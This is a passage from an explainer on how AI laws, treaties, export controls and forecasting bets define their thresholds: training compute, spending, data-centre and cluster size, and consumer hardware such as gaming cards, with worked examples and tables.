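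These recommendations aren't binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on them from January 2027, but Wiblin notes that Becerra didn't include the cap among the parts he welcomed. The legislature was due to return on December 7, and a law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If legislators chose a new compute threshold in December 2026, developers could by January 2028 reach the same capability with 3.3, 7 or 20 times less compute, at the three rates in the table above. An urgency law would take effect at once but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

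### Capability tests, spending and combined triggers

A capability test measures what legislators care about more directly than training compute does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the White House's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, which is the basis for a classified benchmark. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions, and keeps dangerous questions away from the public. But a developer without access can't predict whether a planned model will qualify, or easily challenge the result. A frontier developer's blueprint, published a day after the order, would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, the government's main evaluator.

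Both public and secret tests can give different results depending on how the examiner runs them, as GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The International AI Safety Report also warns that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. And someone has to decide which models to test. Compute is an easy way to make that choice, which supports Heim and Koessler's argument for using it as a filter.

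Better algorithms are less likely to take a company below a spending threshold than below a compute threshold. A company that needs ten times less compute for each model usually spends the savings on more experiments or on serving more users, so its yearly budget may not fall. A test based on AI spending could cover a company like Anthropic whatever the size of each Claude model. The FRONTIER Act's spending test doesn't do this, because it applies only to companies that have already crossed the 10^26 compute threshold. A developer's spending is also a poor guide to a particular model, since a small team that starts from another company's open model may create something dangerous on a modest budget.

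The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, combines more indicators than any of these laws. Its list includes a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 AI employees, and training compute above 10^26 operations. A commission could adjust the compute figure, and the measure adds a separate requirement about the capabilities of the developer's systems. A long list makes the rules harder to avoid, but some of the indicators can change even if the models don't. For example, a fall in the stock market can reduce a company's valuation.

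Four invented models show how the triggers differ. "Strong" here means that the model would reach a dangerous level on a good test of hacking:

| Model and developer's AI spending over three years | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Spending above $1 billion | Dangerous on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $12 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $600 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
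| Weak, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $80 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Strong, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, $60 million | No | No | No | Yes |

The American threshold of 10^26 operations covers only one of the weak models. The lower threshold of 10^25 also covers a strong model and another weak one. A rule that requires both 10^25 operations and a dangerous test result covers only that strong model, while a rule that requires either one covers all four models.

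A law could instead use the 10^25 threshold to decide who must test their models, and the test results to decide who has further duties. The developers of the two weak models would then pay for little beyond testing. The fourth model would still not be covered, because its developer would have no duty to test it. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 would cover it, along with many harmless models. The alternative is to let a regulator designate individual models, as the European Commission can, but that depends on someone outside the company noticing what the model can do.

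## When do many machines count as one cluster or data centre?

A government can regulate machines instead of the number of operations behind a model, by requiring owners to report, register or stop building any installation above a certain size. The rule has to specify which machines to add together. A company with 60,000 chips in each of two buildings, linked by a fast cable, may have one very large cluster, two smaller ones, or none that reaches the limit, depending on whether the rule groups machines by location, network or owner.

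### The reporting order of October 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order left the exact definition to the Commerce Department and supplied one for the meantime. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

- Its machines were in a single data centre.
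- Networking of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them "transitively", which means that two machines count as connected if a chain of other machines joins them.
- It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second for training AI.

The last condition doesn't specify a number format or exclude sparsity, the shortcut that doubles the speeds on NVIDIA's data sheets. At 16 bits without sparsity:

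10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

Switching to 8-bit numbers halves the number of chips, and so does including sparsity:

| Number format | H100s without sparsity | H100s with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 25,300 |

"Theoretical maximum" suggests using the chip's highest speed, and "integer" suggests 8 bits, the only integer format for which NVIDIA lists an H100 speed. But "for training AI" implies a lower speed, because large training runs rarely use sparsity. Depending on the speed used, the smallest reportable cluster could draw from 35 to 139 megawatts, at 1.37 kilowatts per chip. Adding "at 16-bit precision, without sparsity" would have removed the ambiguity.

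The ambiguity affects clusters that can train models above the American thresholds. The cluster of 32,000 H100s that completes 10^26 operations in three months has a capacity of 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits without sparsity, about a third of the order's figure. At 8 bits with sparsity, its capacity is 1.3 × 10^20, so it counts. A cluster with a capacity of exactly 10^20 operations a second would complete the same run in 29 days at 40% utilisation. The order's figure therefore suits a government that wants to know who can finish such a run within a month, but it excludes slower clusters that could finish one given more time.

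The definition also affected rented chips. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Until the department set its own test, a model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met all three conditions. A foreign company that rented 32,000 H100s for slightly more than three months could have exceeded 10^26 operations, but its cluster would have counted only if its speed was measured at 8 bits with sparsity. If the company had divided the chips equally between two data centres, neither cluster would have counted in any number format.

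### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies above the thresholds would have had to report every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire within six months. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters.

The proposal raised the order's network threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second (Mayer Brown, 2024). It also excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. But it still didn't specify a number format, so the limit could be 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits.

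The proposal also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, which made the definition broader. At 16 bits, the company with two buildings has 5.9 × 10^19 operations a second in each. Neither building would have counted under the order if they were separate data centres, but a link of 400 gigabits a second would have made them one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 under the proposal. The company could still have argued that a cable between two towns isn't "data center networking", a phrase in both texts. It could also have kept the clusters separate by limiting the link to 300 gigabits a second, because the rule applied only above that speed.

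Neither text explains how to measure network speed. If each server has eight connections of 200 gigabits a second, each connection is below the proposed figure, but the server can send 1,600 gigabits a second in total. The company would prefer to measure a single connection, while a regulator who wanted to know whether the machines could share a job would have good reason to use the total.

The duty to report is also unclear when several companies share a cluster. If two unrelated companies each keep 55,000 H100s on one network in one building, the machines together meet the definition, but neither company possesses all of them. If an AI company rents the whole cluster for a year, both the renter and the owner could plausibly argue that the other possesses it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department adopted a final rule.

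### Twenty megawatts

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March 2026, defines large installations by electricity and cooling instead of computing speed. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centres on their surroundings. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

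A site counts as an AI data centre if somebody uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". Even without such use, it counts if it has a capacity or peak load of more than 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (a cabinet that holds servers) or cool its hardware with liquid.

A 20-megawatt site can power roughly 14,600 H100s. Together they perform 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits, about a seventh of the figure in Biden's order.

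Rack power is a reasonable sign of AI hardware. An eight-chip H100 server and the equipment around it draw about 11 kilowatts, so a rack with two of them exceeds 20 kilowatts, while a whole rack of ordinary servers often draws less than 10. But on a literal reading, a bank's 25-megawatt data centre would qualify if it could deliver 20 kilowatts to just one rack. A weather service's liquid-cooled supercomputer of the same size would also qualify, even if it never ran an AI model.

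The bill doesn't define "at scale", so the status of smaller sites is unclear. A five-megawatt site can power about 3,600 H100s, enough to run a popular chatbot. It is below the power limit, so its status depends only on whether 3,600 chips amount to AI "at scale". The builder would need to know this before starting work, but the bill gives no number of chips, users or operations.

The bill uses both location and ownership to decide what belongs to one data centre. The buildings must be on one site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and the same entity, or entities under common control, must own or operate them. Two neighbouring buildings of 12 megawatts each count as one installation of 24 megawatts if subsidiaries of the same parent company own them. If their owners are unrelated, the buildings count separately and each stays below the power limit.

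The answer is less clear when a cable joins buildings 50 kilometres apart. Almost every data centre has a network connection to others, so if any cable were enough, "otherwise connected" would cover nearly all of a company's sites. A court would more likely read the phrase in line with "contiguous" and "adjacent", and require something like a shared power supply. Two distant 12-megawatt buildings could then avoid the power test even if both were used for the same model.

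An owner can't avoid the definition by renting out space, because the bill expressly includes buildings with several occupants. A landlord who leases a 30-megawatt building to ten companies still owns the building and its power supply. The bill restricts construction and upgrades, so it has little direct effect on companies that only rent chips.

An upgrade can take a site over the limit. If the owner of a conventional 19-megawatt data centre adds two megawatts and liquid cooling, the site becomes an AI data centre only when the work is finished. The bill doesn't address this case directly. Treating the work as construction of a new AI data centre would fit the bill's purpose better, because otherwise an owner could build an ordinary site first and convert it later.

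The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order of July 2025, is meant to make permits faster, the opposite aim to that of Sanders's bill, and its limit is much higher. It defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI work. Builders would want to be above the order's limit but below the bill's. A new 50-megawatt AI site would be too small to be a data centre project under the order but large enough to fall under the bill's moratorium.

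### Sixteen H100s

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, has proposed a far lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each government would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. It would also have to submit a register of the clusters' locations, chips and connections within 120 days, and update it at least every 90 days. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the limit of 16.

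The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. Sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second and have a TPP of 253,184. This limit is about 6,300 times lower than the order's 10^20 operations a second. It also avoids the order's ambiguity about number formats, because TPP adjusts for bit length and the draft excludes sparsity.

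A cluster is also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit is stricter for some chips. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an owner could keep only nine H200s outside a monitored facility. *Article II*, an earlier draft on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had no memory limit and would have allowed 16 H200s.

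Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to train a model across many small clusters. When the links between sites are slow, each site usually needs its own copy of the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for at most 80 billion parameters.

The draft adds chips together if any of three conditions is met:

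- The chips are physically in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between their servers is more than 25 gigabits a second.
- A network lets them work on a job together.

Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly at the limit, so the rules don't cover them, but adding a third server makes them a covered cluster. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 newer chips, is equivalent to about 180 H100s, or about 11 times the limit.

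Scher and colleagues set a threshold of 25 gigabits a second for the link between machines in a cluster. Two buildings with 12 H100s each would count as one cluster of 24 if a link of 40 gigabits a second joined them. With a link of 10 gigabits a second, they would count together only if they shared work. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It is also fast enough to be useful for training, since a link at that speed can carry the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model in 45 seconds.

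The condition about shared work also covers machines joined by slower links, but it makes a cluster's status depend on how its owner uses it. Suppose a company has 16 H100s in each of eight offices, with ordinary internet connections. It has no covered cluster until it starts training one model across all eight offices, at which point the 128 chips count as one cluster. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, those chips would take about three months to perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for any training run. Developers can now train a single model across distant sites, which weakens any test based on location.

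A test based on ownership would cover the eight offices before the training started, but the draft doesn't have one. The draft does bar governments from splitting up clusters to escape the limit, and it prohibits moving small sets of chips between sites to avoid monitoring. One drawback of an ownership test is that a hospital group with two H100s in each of ten hospitals would have to register them, even if the machines only analysed scans locally.

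Customers could still rent large numbers of chips in monitored facilities. Some owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips remotely. The draft is less clear about a customer who rents 16 chips from each of eight unrelated owners and makes them work together. The customer has created a covered cluster, although no owner has more than 16 chips. The treaty binds governments, so national law would have to determine whether the customer or the owners had broken the rules.

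Scher and colleagues justify the limit of 16 partly by how long a training run would take. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to perform 10^24. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, but Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall to eight. The earlier draft describes 16 as twice the limit that the book called clearly safe.

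### How many gaming cards reach the limit?

MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At that ratio, it would take between 48 and 160 home machines to equal 16 H100s. The best gaming cards are faster than that. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 reaches about 419 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity, so:

15,824 ÷ 419 ≈ 37.8

A set of 38 cards is therefore over the limit. This speed applies when the card also adds up its results in 16-bit numbers. Training usually keeps the sums in 32-bit numbers for accuracy, which halves the speed of NVIDIA's gaming cards but not that of the H100. The draft doesn't specify which speed to use:

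| Card | Memory | Cards over the limit at full speed | Cards over the limit at half speed | Cards over the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 38 | 76 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 | 96 | 54 |

The memory limit makes this ambiguity much less important. An owner of RTX 5090s who insisted on the lower speed would still exceed the limit at 41 cards, instead of 38. Under the earlier draft, which had no memory limit, using the lower speed would have raised the number from 38 to 76.

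Gaming cards also weaken the argument that nobody will cross the limit by accident. At about $2,500 each, 38 RTX 5090s cost $95,000, less than a fifth of the price of 16 H100s. That is still far more than an ordinary household could spend, but an internet café could own 40 gaming computers with these cards. They would count as a cluster because they are in the same place, even if nobody had ever used them for AI. One of the draft's own examples is three H100 servers "residing in the same building", so a literal reader could even add up the computers of unrelated tenants in a block of flats.

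Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they want a limit that ordinary people won't break. The draft describes AI chips as designed "primarily" for AI, which seems to exclude gaming cards, but then includes GPUs and other hardware that people can repurpose. It leaves the exact definition to an annex. Requiring the chips to have a common owner or to work together would exclude the block of flats but not the café, which would need an exemption for machines that people use separately.

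### Five installations under four definitions

The table applies all four definitions to invented cases. For the order and the Commerce proposal, it uses 16-bit speeds without sparsity.

| Installation | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | Moratorium bill | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 H100s in each of two towns, one owner, linked at 400 gigabits a second | No | Probably, as one cluster | Yes, each site | Yes, as one cluster |
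| Landlord's 30-megawatt building, ten AI companies with 2,000 H100s each | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled weather supercomputer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 16 H100s in each of eight offices, one owner, ordinary internet | No | No | Probably not | Only if they work together |
| Internet café with 40 RTX 5090s | No | No | No | Yes, if gaming cards count |

At 8 bits, each site in the first row would have 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second and would count under the order on its own. The other answers for the order and the proposal would stay the same.

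Forecasters who ask who will own the first cluster of a million H100-equivalents also have to choose whether to count by owner, location or network. A cloud company with 300,000 in each of four cities has one cluster of 1.2 million if they are counted by owner, but four clusters of 300,000 if they are counted by location. Counting by network could give either result, depending on the speed of the links between the cities, which companies rarely publish. If the company rents all of them to one AI developer, either company could be said to "have" the cluster.

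## Do home computers count?

As home computers get faster, they can fall under rules meant for much larger machines. American export controls covered an Apple desktop computer in 1999 and a graphics card for video games in 2023. Many bets about AI require a model to run on a home computer, but the best home computer at settlement may hold a much larger model than the best one when the parties made the bet.

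### The Power Mac G4

For more than a decade until 2006, the US government scored computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula, called Composite Theoretical Performance, added up the peak speeds of a machine's processing units and gave less credit for operations on shorter numbers:

credit per operation = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96)

In the MTOPS score, a 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. Industry leaders praised the decision, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993).

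By 1999, US export rules sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies to states the government accused of supporting terrorism. Tier 3 contained countries it considered possible security risks, such as China and Russia. An exporter had to notify the government before sending a Tier 3 country any machine above 2,000 MTOPS, and needed a licence if the buyer was military. The details are in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999).

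Apple announced the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999, at prices from $1,599. TechJunkie, a consumer technology site, gives the 450-megahertz version a score of 2,775 MTOPS. That figure is plausible, because the G4's vector unit could perform eight 32-bit operations per clock cycle:

450 million × 8 × 2/3 = 2,400 MTOPS

The processor's other units would account for the rest. If the score rises in proportion to clock speed, the cheapest version, which ran at 400 megahertz, scored about 2,470 and was also over the limit.

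Steve Jobs, then Apple's interim chief executive, said the government classed the G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to more than 50 countries (HPCwire's *Apple Tries to Get G4 Export Ban Lifted* (1999)). An Apple advertisement joked that the government had classified it as a weapon (Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*). These claims exaggerated the restriction, because a civilian in a Tier 3 country could buy a G4 once Apple had notified the government, unless officials decided to require a licence. In July 1999, two months before the launch, the government had announced that it would raise the limit to 6,500 MTOPS, and the increase took effect on January 23, 2000.

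The notices were still a burden for a product sold in large numbers. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that an exporter needed 45 minutes to complete the form by hand. That is little time to spend on the sale of a supercomputer, but it adds up over thousands of desktop computers.

### Why the government changed the limit

Officials explained the increase at a briefing on July 1, 1999. Commerce Secretary William Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that would have come under the controls that year without the change, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999). Podesta expected laptops above 2,000 MTOPS to be on sale by mail order that autumn. In a fact sheet, the White House predicted that tens of thousands of machines at that level would soon be available.

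Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre argued that the government could check how buyers used a product if its makers produced ten a month, but not if they produced 100,000. He also doubted that speed was a good measure of danger, because engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, and a smaller machine can do the same work by running for longer.

Hamre said the national security agencies had opposed raising the limit automatically in line with the fastest or most widely available computers, because they wanted people to judge each increase. He proposed a review every six months. But Congress required a further six months' notice before some increases took effect, so a limit could be a year out of date by the time it changed. Podesta wanted to cut the notice period to one month.

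The government kept raising its limits. In 2002, for example, it raised one for general-purpose microprocessors from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002). It then replaced the MTOPS score altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap processors had gained many short-number operations for multimedia, which could double a machine's apparent scientific performance. Officials had considered counting processors, or including memory and network speed, but these options raised problems of definition or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

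The new score, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The limit was 0.75, so a machine without vector processors needed 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second to reach it. The 450-megahertz G4, which Apple had advertised as a supercomputer, could perform at most about 0.9 billion. That gives it a score of 0.00027, and the limit was almost 2,800 times higher.

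By 2023 the limit had risen to 70, but the score had become a poor measure of AI hardware because it doesn't count operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which neural networks mostly use. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a single chip scores about 20.

### The RTX 4090 and its slower twin

The government therefore controls AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which gives credit for short-number operations again. The main limit is 4,800. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 at $1,599, is above it. The card has 512 tensor cores, the units that do most of its AI calculations, and each performs 128 16-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle:

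512 × 128 × 2 × 2.52 billion cycles ≈ 330.3 trillion operations a second

330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* gives the same score. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* describes TPP as double the highest throughput times the bit length. The doubling is there because a multiply-add is usually counted as two operations. Data sheets already include this doubling, so a reader who applied PC Gamer's formula to a speed from NVIDIA's data sheet would double it again and get 10,570.

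The rule took effect on November 17, 2023. NVIDIA told investors that the rule required licences for the RTX 4090 as well as data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100, according to TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China*.

The rule is more lenient towards chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. These chips are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. If it is 4,800 or above, exporters need a licence to ship them to China and certain other countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) makes the chips eligible for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. This exception lets an exporter ship after notifying the government, unless officials object.

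Data-centre chips can need a licence at much lower scores, depending on their performance per square millimetre. NVIDIA's L40, a data-centre card based on the same chip design as the RTX 4090, has a TPP of only about 2,900, but NVIDIA listed it among the restricted products.

NVIDIA then made the RTX 4090D for China. It has 456 tensor cores instead of 512, which lowers its TPP to 4,707, about 2% below the limit of 4,800. Tom's Hardware reports that it is about 10% slower than the original in AI work and 5% slower in games. Owners can also overclock it (run it above its rated speed) to match the original. Raising the clock from 2,520 to 2,570 megahertz is enough to put its TPP over the limit. So the limit changed which card NVIDIA sold in China, but made little difference to what a buyer there could do with one card.

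In February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* corrected the part of the control list that covers these chips. It kept the limit of 4,800 and the lower limits of 2,400 and 1,600, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. The newer RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, 40% above the 4,800 limit. Chip controls change often, so a bet or contract that borrows the limit should give the date of the version it uses.

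### How far one card lags behind the frontier

For most bettors, the quality of the models a home machine can run matters more than the machine's speed. Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one gaming card were usually six to 12 months behind the best models of any size.

The comparison starts with memory. A card has to hold the model's parameters, a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far, and some supporting software. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of compression to 4 bits. For a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, it allows 6.6 gibibytes for the cache and two for the software (a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte). For the RTX 4090, with 22.4 gibibytes:

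13.6 for 27 billion parameters + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 gibibytes

In practice, Epoch AI sets the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. It then fits one trend line to the best small open models and another to the best models overall, and measures the average time between the two lines:

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
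|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined results of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of the MMLU exam | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

The first three measures aren't independent, because the index includes both of the other tests. The lag is longest when measured by users' votes. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag in test scores.

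Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, so they don't show whether the lag was still six to 12 months in late 2026, after another year of rapid progress at the frontier.

### Did o1 fit on one card by August 2025?

Epoch AI's scores can be used to test a typical forecasting question. Suppose two people had bet in December 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model, that a model on one consumer card would match it by the end of August 2025. The best scores in Epoch AI's data are:

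| Measure | o1 | Best on an RTX 5090 | Best on an RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 75% | 74% | 68.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 84% | 82% | 77% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 52 | 53 | 49 |
| LM Arena | 1,398 | 1,382 | 1,363 |

The answer is "Yes" only with the RTX 5090 and the Artificial Analysis index. The RTX 5090 wasn't yet on sale when the parties made the bet, so they would also have had to agree on whether newer cards counted.

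Longer answers also leave less memory for the model. The four best scores on the RTX 5090 came from two 30-billion-plus-parameter reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Epoch AI notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which increases the cache to about 15 gibibytes. The RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for either model unless the user shrank the cache or compressed the model further.

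A question about "a laptop" is even less precise. An expensive laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory shared between its processor and graphics chip can hold a compressed model with 200 billion parameters, five times Epoch AI's limit for the RTX 5090. An ordinary laptop is limited to models around the size of EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, which has 7.8 billion parameters and was released in March 2025. That model scored 62.6% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly above OpenAI's o1-mini, released six months earlier.

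The definition of "run" needs a minimum speed. A computer can read a model's parameters from its disk when they don't fit in memory, but a dense model needs all of them for every token. A dense model with 400 billion parameters takes up 216 gigabytes when compressed. A fast disk that reads seven gigabytes a second would take 31 seconds per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than eight hours. Without a minimum speed in the terms, a bettor could still correctly claim that the model runs on a home computer.

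A real forecast has similar gaps. In a conference talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model in the class of GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, by late 2027. He meant a new model of equivalent ability, not GLM-5.2 itself. He called the estimate conservative, and Epoch AI's older trend supports him. Even if GLM-5.2 had matched the best models in mid-2026, a lag of six to 12 months would put its equivalent on one card by mid-2027. But "class" could refer to test scores or to usefulness in long programming jobs, and Osman could easily be right about the first and wrong about the second, because long jobs need a large cache.

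### Could very capable AI run on one gaming card?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think that a system as capable as a human expert at research and planning could eventually run on a graphics card like the RTX 2070, a 2018 model with eight gigabytes of memory. They expect the first such system to need far more hardware, because its developers will build it in a hurry and without a good theory of intelligence. Many copies of that system, working much faster than people, could then do the equivalent of centuries of research and find a far more efficient design.

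Sceptics reply that engineers usually have to give up something else for each gain in efficiency, and that the gains eventually run out. Steam engines improved about a hundredfold from the first models, but could never exceed 100% efficiency. One sceptical estimate assumes that a system equivalent to a human brain needs the memory of 800 H100s, or 64,000 gigabytes. Fitting it on an RTX 2070 would require an 8,000-fold reduction. Removing unneeded connections might shrink the system tenfold, and storing numbers in fewer bits might shrink it another tenfold, which would still leave it 80 times too large.

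This calculation assumes that the efficient system is a compressed version of the first one. Those who take the threat seriously expect a different design. They point out that a network with 50 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest language models, can play Go well. They also argue that nobody knows the minimum computation for general intelligence, whereas physics sets a known limit on the efficiency of steam engines. The sceptics' best response is that Go is a narrow game with perfect information. A system that designs new technology would also need real prototypes and experiments, which take time however clever the software is.

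Epoch AI's data weaken the sceptics' estimate of a hundredfold saving but don't settle the dispute. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. A year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 came out, Google's Gemma 2 beat that version on GPQA-Diamond and LM Arena with 27 billion parameters, about 67 times fewer, before any compression. But GPT-4 probably used only some of its parameters for each token, and a similar test score doesn't mean that the small model knows as much. The data show that small models can match older large ones, but they provide no evidence that a system far beyond today's best could fit in eight gigabytes.

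The disagreement matters for rules that exempt home computers. If the sceptics are right, a government can control the most dangerous systems by controlling data centres. If they are wrong, the exemption would fail as soon as someone found and leaked an efficient design. Because the government couldn't realistically inspect every gaming computer afterwards, it would have to prevent the large-scale training and research that led to the design.

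### Four ways to define a consumer machine

A drafter can define consumer hardware by its price, its marketing, its memory or its speed. The table applies a sample version of each definition to five products, with approximate prices:

| Product | Costs at most $3,000 | Sold mainly for home use | At most 32 GB for AI | TPP below 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 5090 at $2,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
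| Laptop with 128 GB of shared memory | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| L40 data-centre card | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ten-year-old data-centre card with 24 GB, second-hand | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A price limit keeps up with technology, because $3,000 buys a faster machine every few years. But inflation slowly makes the limit stricter. The $1,599 that Apple charged for the cheapest G4 in 1999 is roughly $3,000 in 2026 dollars. Shortages can also push a gaming card over the limit for a few months. The clause needs to specify whether the limit covers one card or the whole computer, and whether second-hand prices count.

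A definition based on how a chip is marketed needs no updates as chips improve, but it gives the manufacturer too much influence over which chips count. NVIDIA can sell similar chips as a gaming card and a data-centre card, and buyers can put gaming cards in data centres. The 2023 rule partly deals with this by adding a speed limit, but that limit needs updating as chips get faster, as the old MTOPS limit did.

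The memory of the best gaming cards has grown slowly, from 24 gigabytes in 2022 to 32 in 2025, so a memory limit describes home machines fairly well for several years. But the models that fit within that limit improve quickly. Among models small enough for an RTX 4090, the best GPQA-Diamond score in Epoch AI's data rose from 36% in June 2024 to 68.9% in April 2025. A memory limit is therefore useful in a bet about the progress of small models, but a law that uses one to exempt harmless machines will cover increasingly dangerous models each year.

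Limits on computing speed become outdated fastest. Laptops reached the 1993 supercomputer limit after six years, and the best gaming card already exceeded the TPP limit of 4,800 on the day the government adopted it. Manufacturers can also design a product to fall just under the limit, as NVIDIA did with the RTX 4090D. The advantage of a speed limit is that exporters can calculate whether a product exceeds it before selling anything.

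Another possible test, drawn from Hamre's argument about products sold by the hundred thousand, is the number of units sold. This fits the ordinary meaning of consumer hardware and adjusts over time. But manufacturers rarely publish sales for each model, and nobody knows the figure when a product first goes on sale.

Bettors can keep any of these definitions from changing over time by naming specific hardware when they make the bet. A bet on "one RTX 4090, or any card with no more memory or speed" tests how much small models improve. A bet on "the best gaming card on sale at settlement" also tests progress in chips. In the o1 example, that wording would have changed the answer on the Artificial Analysis index from "No" to "Yes".

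## Who can check that a limit was kept?

A contest organiser who runs the entrants' programs can measure their time and memory directly. A regulator usually relies on the developer's records. Two people who bet on a company's next model can do neither, and normally depend on outside estimates. The table starts with the limits that are easiest to check:

| Limit | Organiser who runs the program | Regulator with the developer's records | Bettors |
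|---|---|---|---|
| Time and memory in the final test | Measures both | Reads them in logs | Know only what the developer announces |
| Cost of running the model | Knows the bill | Reads it in logs | Multiply tokens by a public price, if both exist |
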